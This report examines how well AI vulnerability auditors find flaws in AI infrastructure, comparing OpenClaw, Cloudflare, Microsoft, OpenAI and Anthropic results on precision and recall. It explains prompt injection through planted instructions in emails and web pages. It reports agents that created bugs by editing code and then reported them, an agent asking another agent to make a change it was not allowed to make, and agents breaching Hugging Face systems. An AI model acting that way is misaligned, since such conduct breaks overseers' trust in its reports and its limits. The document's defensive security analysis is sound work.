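In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in an email or web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. An auditor may find no faulty code, because the code that fetched the text and the code that carried out the instructions can both work as written. Akhond and colleagues illustrate a similar problem that involves no attacker. A user asks the agent to debug a project, and the agent reads a settings file that contains passwords and includes them in its answer.

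Developers can reduce the harm by limiting what an agent can do. Steinberger says the risk comes from combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send messages out. Removing any one of these helps but makes the assistant less useful. OpenClaw's maintainers normally close prompt injection reports as out of scope unless the attack also gets past a boundary the software is supposed to enforce.

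According to Steinberger, stronger models have become better at handling text that the software labels as untrusted, while small models not trained against these attacks are a particular concern. The same code could therefore resist an attack with one model and fail with another, and an auditor who reads only the code cannot tell which will happen.

Some flaws become serious only in combination. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorts 470 OpenClaw advisories by the part of the system affected and the attacker's technique. Some parts relied on identities that could change, and others misread the text of commands they were supposed to block. Because each part decided separately whom to trust, an attacker could chain weaknesses across several of them. Independent agents that each read one part would have trouble finding such a chain.

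### AI audits of OpenClaw

By February 2026, OpenClaw had published 73 advisories, and Fort credits AISLE's AI system with 15 of them, more than any other source. Of those 15 flaws, one was rated critical, nine high and five moderate. Most allowed someone to bypass the checks on who may instruct the agent. AISLE has a product to promote, but OpenClaw's maintainers confirmed these findings by publishing the advisories.

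Fort does not say how many of AISLE's reports the project rejected, so the system's precision is unknown. Its recall was probably low, because by the end of April OpenClaw had published another 462 advisories, over six times as many as in February. The project was changing quickly, so some of these flaws must have been in newer code, but it seems unlikely that all of them were.

Trail of Bits carried out a later audit with help from Codex, and its own experts reviewed the results. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's announcement, reports 24 confirmed flaws, of which two were high severity, 16 medium and six low. The project fixed all the actionable ones. There were 27 private advisories for the 24 flaws, so even a carefully reviewed audit had slightly more advisories than flaws.

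The audit found far fewer serious flaws than AISLE had. OpenClaw may have become safer in the seven months between the two, or the human reviewers may have rated flaws more cautiously. The recurring problems were still about permissions. They included two kinds that a crash detector would miss: limits that did not carry over from one step of a request to the next, and tasks that kept running with access the owner had since withdrawn.

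OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes the audit as part of a programme, run with OpenAI, in which security engineers check findings before they reach the maintainers of open-source projects. OpenAI also makes Codex, supports OpenClaw and employs Steinberger, so it has an interest in a good result. Trail of Bits is a separate company, so its confirmation of the 24 flaws is more convincing. But the summary does not give the number of Codex's candidates that the reviewers rejected.

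### Findings in MLflow, NVIDIA and Tencent software

*Cycode's AI Scanner Found 38 Bugs in MLflow* (Smith, 2026) describes a scan by the security company Cycode of MLflow, a program for recording machine-learning experiments and managing the models they produce. The scanner produced 87 candidate flaws and reported 38 after removing duplicates and tracing each one to a cause. The 38 include the published flaw that the test was about and others of familiar types, such as allowing access to files outside a permitted folder.

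The figures come from Ronen Slavin, Cycode's chief technology officer, and Smith reports no confirmation by MLflow's maintainers, so the 38 are findings that Cycode considers real. The 44% of candidates that were kept (38 of 87) is not a measure of precision, because some of the 49 discarded candidates were duplicates and nobody outside the company has checked the rest.

MLflow was also one of six projects that Cycode used openly while developing the scanner, so the result is weaker evidence of how the scanner would perform on unfamiliar code. The four other applications that Cycode set aside for testing were deliberately vulnerable programs. The MLflow version was old and had a known flaw, so other people may already have found and fixed some of the 38. Slavin said the published benchmark shows that the scanner can find flaws, but not how often it does.

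Some of the security company Trend Micro's findings have stronger confirmation. Its *Introducing ÆSIR* describes a system in which AI agents search for flaws and human researchers check each one before reporting it. The company says the system has uncovered 21 critical CVEs in AI software since mid-2025.

| Software | Entries on Trend Micro's list |
|---|---|
| Tencent's machine-learning projects | 10 |
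| NVIDIA's AI software | 8 |
| Tools that connect models to other programs | 2 |
| MLflow | 1 |

The list has 21 entries but only 19 different CVE numbers, because two appear twice. "Critical" is also too strong for at least one entry, which scored 7.3 out of 10, rated "high" on the usual scale. All ten Tencent entries are the same type of flaw, unsafe loading of saved data, often in code that loads a partly trained model. An agent that has learned to recognise this mistake in one project can look for it in many others, so the total reflects how common the mistake is more than how many kinds of flaw the system can find.

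Trend Micro reports that NVIDIA patched two flaws in GR00T, its software for robots, in August 2025. Trend Micro's researchers then directed the AI system to examine the patches and found a way around each. NVIDIA patched those in November, so two of the entries on the list exist because the first patches were incomplete. NVIDIA's patches support Trend Micro's claims about these four flaws. Trend Micro does not describe a response from Tencent or give a false positive rate for any of the software.

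### vLLM's public record

vLLM, a program that serves language models, has a public record that is hard to count. Corgea, which sells tools for checking code, lists 100 entries for it, but these contain only 71 different CVE numbers. Another 23 entries repeat a number that is already on the list. The remaining six are GitHub advisories labelled as duplicates. Most of the repetition seems to come from databases recording one discovery twice, since many of the paired entries have the same title.

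Two entries for the same flaw can also have different severity ratings. One flaw involving untrusted image files is rated 8.1 (high) in one entry and 9.8 (critical) in the other. A team that prioritizes by score might treat the flaw as urgent or not, depending on which entry it reads.

The 71 CVE numbers are probably not the full total. Corgea also lists exactly 100 entries for OpenClaw, which has published more than 500 advisories, so Corgea's lists probably stop at 100. The OpenClaw list contains labelled duplicates too. But counting only CVE records would have missed many of OpenClaw's flaws. By March 10, 2026, the project had published 255 advisories, and VulnCheck had identified 170 without a CVE number. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) reports that VulnCheck offered to look into assigning the numbers, but an OpenClaw maintainer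 replied that GitHub advisories were enough for now.

Several vLLM entries concern earlier repairs. A 2025 flaw in how the program loaded untrusted data led to two more entries, one for added protection and one because an attacker could still get around the fix. A third entry describes an incomplete fix for a different flaw, and a fourth describes a flaw that an earlier repair had missed in a similar part of the code. Both vLLM and GR00T needed second repairs, so an auditor that checks whether a patch works may be as useful as one that looks for new flaws.

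About half of the vLLM flaws with a descriptive title let someone crash or overload the server. These are easier to verify than most flaws in OpenClaw, because a checker can send a request that triggers the flaw and see whether the server stops responding. The checker still has to decide whether an ordinary user could send it. Other flaws are leaks between users or missing permission checks, which usually cause no visible failure.

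Corgea does not say who found the flaws, whether they used AI, or how many other reports vLLM's maintainers rejected. The list is evidence of what goes wrong in model-serving software, but not of how reliable any auditor is.

### AI coding tools at Pwn2Own Berlin

At Pwn2Own, researchers compete to break into widely used products with working attacks. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative ran the 2026 contest in Berlin from May 14 to 16. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports that contestants tried to break into ten of the 13 AI products on offer.

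Among the coding tools, five teams attacked Codex, four attacked Claude Code and two attacked Cursor. One of these 11 attempts failed and three used a flaw that was already known, so even these expert teams produced duplicates. Contestants also succeeded against NVIDIA software, Chroma (a database for AI applications), and Ollama and LM Studio, which run models on a user's own machine. An attempt on Oracle's AI database failed.

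According to Trend Micro, the flaws in all three coding agents had similar causes. The agents rely on ordinary developer tools, some of which have gained powerful features that become dangerous when an agent uses them. The agents also ask users to approve risks they may not be able to judge, so a permission prompt can work as designed and still leave the user unprotected.

In the disclosure sessions that the article's writer attended, every team had used a language model at some stage. Nearly all used one to write the required report on their attack, and many used a coding agent to look for flaws. All of them reported a high false positive rate in this search, but the article gives no figures. Its writer compares this to ordinary bug hunting, which also has many dead ends, and thinks AI's main advantage is speed.

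The false positives took up the contestants' time but did not reach the companies whose products they attacked, because a team could not win with a flaw that did not work. The contest is therefore good evidence that experts using AI can find real flaws in AI products, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if the same agents sent their findings straight to maintainers. Nobody in those sessions reported using Claude Mythos, so the false positive rate may be out of date for the strongest models.

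### Where precision and recall are missing

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) reports both recall and precision for a scanner of agent software, but the scanner uses fixed rules instead of a language model. Zhang, Nian and Zhao tested it on 22 code samples with 42 labelled flaws, including commands built from untrusted input, exposed passwords, and excessive permissions in the files that connect agents to their tools. The scanner found 40 of the 42 flaws (95.2% recall) and raised six false alarms (87.0% precision). Semgrep, a general code scanner, found ten flaws and raised no false alarms.

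Zhang and colleagues built both the scanner and the test, so the test favours the types of flaw that the scanner's rules cover. On simpler artificial examples, the scanner had 100% recall and 98.5% precision. Its results were lower on the 42 flaws, some of which came from published vulnerabilities, and could fall further in a large project. Agent Audit follows data only within a single function, so it would probably miss many of the permission problems in OpenClaw that arise between steps. It also cannot test whether a running agent would obey a malicious instruction.

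| Evidence | Who confirmed the flaws | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports to OpenClaw | OpenClaw's maintainers | About 42%, for people and AI together | Unknown |
| AISLE's audit of OpenClaw | OpenClaw's maintainers | Not published | Not published |
| Trail of Bits' audit of OpenClaw | Trail of Bits and the project | Not published | Not published |
| Cycode's scan of MLflow | Cycode only | Not published | Not published |
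| Trend Micro's audits | Its own researchers, and NVIDIA for the four GR00T flaws | Not published | Not published |
| Pwn2Own Berlin | The contest's organisers | Low during the search, with no figures | Not measured |
| Agent Audit's benchmark | The scanner's developers, who labelled the samples | 87.0% | 95.2% |

The study of agent skills gives a more realistic estimate of recall, about 89%, because it used published skills. But people reviewed every flagged case, and skills are much smaller than a program like vLLM or OpenClaw.

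OpenClaw and vLLM have enough published and fixed flaws for researchers to measure recall as Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did at Airbnb, by giving an auditor the code from just before each fix. No one seems to have published such a result for either project. Measuring precision would require the maintainers to judge every finding an auditor reported, including those a company would normally discard before announcing its total.

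## How far labs can rely on AI auditors for their own infrastructure

False reports to OpenClaw typically described behaviour that its developers had intended. An organisation that audits its own code can avoid much of this problem, because its staff know who should be able to do what and can tell the auditor. They can also test a suspected flaw under the organisation's actual settings and fix it without agreeing a disclosure date with outsiders.

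Corrections can improve later audits too. Codex Security, an auditing agent from OpenAI, writes a threat model for each project, which developers can edit. When they change the severity of a finding, the agent can use the correction to refine the threat model for its next scan. At Anthropic, once an agent discovers a type of bug, the company updates the standing instructions its coding agents follow when writing new code, as deputy security chief Jason Clinton explains in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*.

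An organisation still has no complete list of its own flaws, so recall, the share of those flaws that an auditor finds, is as hard to measure as it is for other code.

### How Cloudflare searches its own code

Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of millions of internet applications, first asked a general coding agent to look for vulnerabilities. According to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), one session could usefully cover perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line project before the agent ran out of working memory. The company then built a harness that splits the work into many small tasks. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes its eight stages.

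| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Recon | Agents map the code, write a threat model and decide which kinds of attack to look for |
| Hunt | Each agent looks for one kind of attack and can compile and run code to test its ideas |
| Validate | Ordinary code checks that the cited files exist, then a separate agent tries to disprove the finding |
| Gapfill | The harness creates new tasks for areas that have had little attention |
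| Dedup | Code and agents merge findings with the same cause |
| Trace | An agent follows the flaw into other Cloudflare programs that use the same code |
| Feedback | The harness rewrites later instructions in response to failed or shallow searches |
| Report | A script writes up the results |

The Trace stage depends on access that outside researchers rarely have. A flaw in a shared library matters only if an attacker's input can reach it through a program that uses the library. Cloudflare can check this by searching all of its own programs.

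Cloudflare's agents sometimes edited the source code to make their attacks work, then reported the bugs they had created. The harness therefore requires a proof of concept that runs on the original code. It also makes each agent state who the attacker is and what boundary the flaw crosses before filing a finding.

Surviving findings go to a second system, which runs on a different model. This system removes more duplicates, looks up how Cloudflare has deployed the program, and prepares a patch. A person must review every patch. Cloudflare introduced tight controls on repairs after a few AI-written patches fixed the original bug but broke something else.

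Cloudflare cannot always give an agent the right test environment, even with full control of its systems. Agents can record any tool or setting they lack on a "wishlist", and had made 25,472 such requests across 128 repositories, or about 200 per repository. One agent needed a virtual machine running a particular operating system to confirm its proof of concept.

### From 20,799 candidates to 7,245 findings

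According to Anthropic, Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview by May 2026, 400 of them of high or critical severity. The Cloudflare team, which had to deal with the findings, thought the false positive rate was better than human testers', but there is no published figure to support this.

In June, Cloudflare published totals for everything its harness had found, using various models.

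| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates from the harness | 20,799 |
| Left after validation | About 12,057 |
| Total after adding another harness's findings | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Set aside as low risk or filed against the wrong code | 1,154 |
| Left for engineering teams | 7,245 |

The final number is at most 35% of the raw candidates, since some of the 7,245 findings came from the other harness. This percentage does not measure precision, because many of the discarded candidates were duplicates of real flaws and others still needed a person to reproduce them. Cloudflare tells its agents to deliberately over-report, because an attacker may be able to combine a minor weakness with others. Cloudflare does not say how many of the 7,245 findings its engineers accepted.

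The share of candidates rejected at the first validation fell from 40% to 11% over time. Cloudflare credits better background information from the Recon stage, but a more lenient validator would also reject fewer candidates.

Projects in languages such as C and C++ produced more false positives than others. That is mildly encouraging for AI infrastructure, where Python is the most common language, although memory-error detectors help less with Python code.

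Cloudflare declines to give a recall figure because it considers any estimate speculative, but its indirect evidence suggests that a single search misses many bugs. One run of its original auditing instructions found about half the bugs that several runs found, and those tended to be the simpler ones. Repeated runs of the full harness still find new bugs. Different models also find different bugs in the same code, as in Echo's study, although Cloudflare doesn't publish the overlap.

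### Microsoft's known flaws and its SharePoint backlog

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes MDASH, a harness that uses more than 100 specialised agents and several models. Microsoft measured MDASH's recall by running it on old versions of two Windows components and comparing the results with flaws that its security team had confirmed over five years.

| Test | Flaws found | Plausible range for recall |
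|---|---|---|
| Windows log-file component | 96% of 28 | 82% to 99% |
| Windows networking component | 7 of 7 | 65% to 100% |
| Private practice driver with planted flaws | 21 of 21 | 85% to 100% |

MDASH also raised no false alarms in the practice driver. Microsoft had never published the driver, so it is unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

The results for the Windows components may overstate how well MDASH finds flaws. Microsoft designed the agents by studying past flaws and their patches, and it does not say whether it left out the flaws used in the test. It also wrote an add-on for testing log files, so MDASH might do worse on components without one. Microsoft cautions that the results do not predict how many of the next flaws in the log-file component MDASH would find.

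Microsoft also had access to Claude Mythos Preview, and its main difficulty was fixing the bugs the model found. ProPublica viewed a recording of a mid-May 2026 internal meeting in which a manager said Mythos was finding bugs faster than the company could patch them. In April, Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for managing and sharing documents. The SharePoint group planned to fix the critical bugs first, start on the important ones in August, and then turn to about 300 moderate ones. The internal documents did not mention low-severity bugs.

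These counts come without a false positive rate or an estimate of what Mythos missed, though the manager said that the bugs were real and many were exploitable. Microsoft declined to tell ProPublica how many it had patched since the meeting. A company that owns the code and employs the engineers avoids the delays of outside disclosure, but evidently can still have too few engineers to patch the bugs.

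### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

OpenAI's early auditor, Aardvark, had been running on the company's internal code for several months by October 2025. In tests on selected repositories, it found 92% of the known and planted flaws, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*. OpenAI did not give the number of flaws, the share that were planted, or the precision.

Aardvark became Codex Security in March 2026. OpenAI then reported that false positive rates had fallen by more than 50% during testing, and exaggerated severity ratings by more than 90%. Without the starting rates, these figures are little help in judging the tool's current precision, because a fall of half could be from 80% to 40% or from 10% to 5%. OpenAI also said that Codex Security had found a critical flaw in the separation between customers in OpenAI's own systems, and that its security team had patched this and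 other issues within hours. vLLM's developers also use Codex Security in their normal work.

Later in 2026, OpenAI assigned more than 250 people to an intensive audit of over 100 service areas. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* reports that agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates, close to the 39% in Cloudflare's second system. The agents reproduced 19.5% of findings in a running system, and the false positive rate after this check was 0.81%.

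If that rate applies to the reproduced findings, agents would reproduce about 195 of 1,000 findings, and only one or two of those would be false. An engineer could reasonably trust such a list. But the other 805 would include findings that the agents disproved and findings that they could not test properly. If 5% of those 805 were real, about 40 flaws would remain among them. OpenAI does not report a recall figure.

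Anthropic has published less about the results of auditing its own systems. Its *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) calls Claude "extremely effective" at securing them but gives no numbers. Clinton reports Anthropic's estimate that its current automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the website where people use Claude.

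This is similar to a recall of about 33%, but it probably underestimates recall on ordinary code, because every bug in the sample had already got past the company's earlier checks. Clinton doesn't say how many of the incidents involved security. The share of proposed code changes that receive substantial review comments has also risen from 16% to 54%, but this doesn't show that the reviewers are right more often.

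A lab's infrastructure also includes software written by other people. Anthropic has committed to scanning any open-source package it adopts in the future, and says the projects it has already scanned support much of its infrastructure. OpenAI scans the open-source projects it relies on most. Neither company reports how many flaws it has found in the versions it runs.

| Audit | Precision | Recall |
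|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's own code | "Better than human testers", with no rate | No figure claimed |
| Microsoft's MDASH tests | No false alarms in one practice driver | 96% and 100% of known flaws, 100% of planted ones |
| Mythos in SharePoint | Counts only | Counts only |
| OpenAI's Aardvark | Not published | 92% of known and planted flaws |
| OpenAI's Codex Security | Relative improvements only | Not published |
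| OpenAI's 2026 audit | 0.81% false positives after testing | Not published |
| Anthropic's code review | Not published | About a third of the bugs behind past incidents |

Google also uses a language model to audit its own code. Groß's study of Chrome measured how much that auditor's findings overlapped with a fuzzer's, not how many flaws either one missed.

### The argument for relying on AI auditors

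The amount of new code is a strong reason to use AI auditors. Clinton writes that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges. People could not read all of this code carefully, so for much of it the realistic alternative to an imperfect AI audit is a hurried human review or no review.

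AI auditors are also fast. Cloudflare estimates that, for a typical project of about 30,000 lines, its system can find 80 distinct bugs and propose patches for them in around 14 hours. Installing the patches takes longer because Cloudflare releases them in stages to avoid breaking its services. Patches for the most serious bugs reach its live systems in five days, and the rest take 15 to 20.

Attackers can use similar tools. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argues in *The Defender's Window* that companies must act quickly because models anyone can download are only a few months behind the best ones in cyber capability. Defenders have early access to stronger models and can give them the full source code. OpenAI sells such tools, so it benefits if companies take this advice, but Microsoft's engineers had the same worry. Their deadline was May 31, when they expected the rest of the world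 to catch up. When one of them was reassured that attackers didn't have the source code, colleagues pointed out that parts of it had leaked over the years.

This argument holds even if AI auditors miss many flaws. Every real flaw a company fixes is one fewer for an attacker to find, and the flaws an AI auditor finds most easily are probably the ones an attacker's AI would find too.

How much an AI audit protects a company depends on how far its findings overlap with an attacker's. In Echo's study, the overlap between models was 16%. At that rate, a company that ran one model once and fixed everything it found would remove only about one in six of the flaws that an attacker with a different model would find. Running several models repeatedly should remove more, and a company can afford to do this for its most important systems.

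### Why a clean audit does not prove that a system is safe

A lab can trust a flaw that has been reproduced, even if the AI auditor missed many others. But when the auditor finds nothing, the value of its report depends entirely on its recall, the share of existing flaws it detects.

Suppose a model server has five flaws, and an auditor has an independent 50% chance of finding each one. The auditor would miss all five only about 3% of the time, so a clean report would be good evidence that the server did not have that many. But if all five were of a kind the auditor could not recognise, it would return a clean report no matter how many times it ran. A reader could not tell from the report which case applied.

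Live AI infrastructure does contain undiscovered, exploitable flaws. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) both report that OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

An auditor may also report nothing because it failed to test anything. Cloudflare found that an error from a model provider sometimes arrived as ordinary text, which made a failed task look like a finished one. A search that ends suspiciously quickly has usually crashed somewhere, so Cloudflare's harness repeats any search that finds nothing. OpenAI also had to separate flaws that did not reproduce from tests that could not run.

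Blind spots are harder to detect. Clinton's argument that several review agents, each with a narrow task, "do not share biases and blindspots" is too optimistic if they all run on the same model. In Agarwal's search of OpenSSL, ten agents with different roles all accepted the same false claim. When Claude both writes and reviews code, a mistake it does not recognise could get through both steps.

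A second model can improve recall only if it also searches the code. Cloudflare's validators check the first model's findings, so they can improve precision by rejecting some of them, but they cannot add flaws that the first model missed.

Some weaknesses are in how a system is set up, not in its code. The model server might correctly allow only administrators to delete models, but someone may have made every employee an administrator. An agent that reads the source code would find nothing wrong. Brockman lists incorrect settings and accounts with too many permissions among the weaknesses that OpenAI looks for. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes both weak access controls and insecure software as decades-old problems.

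AI can find many of these weaknesses if it has access to the settings. Brockman asked an OpenAI model to check a simple personal website, and it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes. Several were in the settings of the services behind the site, such as an unencrypted connection between two services. Many of the issues were probably not exploitable on their own. A lab would need to give its auditor similar access to cloud accounts, permissions and passwords, across far more systems.

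The code an auditor reads can also differ from the code that is running. During its audit, OpenAI found that some patches its engineers had merged had not reached all its machines. An auditor reading the latest code would consider those flaws fixed while some servers remained vulnerable.

A report with no serious findings can also mislead. Cloudflare saw Mythos Preview combine several low-severity bugs into one more serious attack. Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic and former chief AI officer at the US National Security Agency, told ProPublica that four low-level flaws can equal a high-severity one. Microsoft replied that it has long considered such combinations when assessing risk. But a company that repairs only the worst flaws leaves in place the minor ones that these attacks combine.

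Wide access also makes the auditing agents part of the infrastructure that needs protection. After a model upgrade at Anthropic, an agent that investigates incidents but cannot change code asked another Claude agent that could change code to make a fix. A human review step stopped the change. Clinton concluded that companies should restrict what agents can reach, including other agents, instead of relying on the instructions given to the agents.

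Since some flaws will remain after any audit, Cloudflare recommends designing systems so that a flaw in one part does not give an attacker access to the others. OpenAI is also trying to ensure that several independent protections would have to fail before anything catastrophic happened.

OpenAI and Anthropic still use outside testers. Anthropic hires them before major launches and pays the public for reports of flaws. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would help test its defences.

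Outside reports can also help a lab estimate its auditor's recall. If outsiders found 20 flaws in recently audited code, and the auditor had already reported 12 of them, its recall on those flaws would be 60%. This estimate would be too high if outsiders and the auditor tended to find the same easy flaws, which is a particular risk with Cathedral because its researchers will be using OpenAI's own models.
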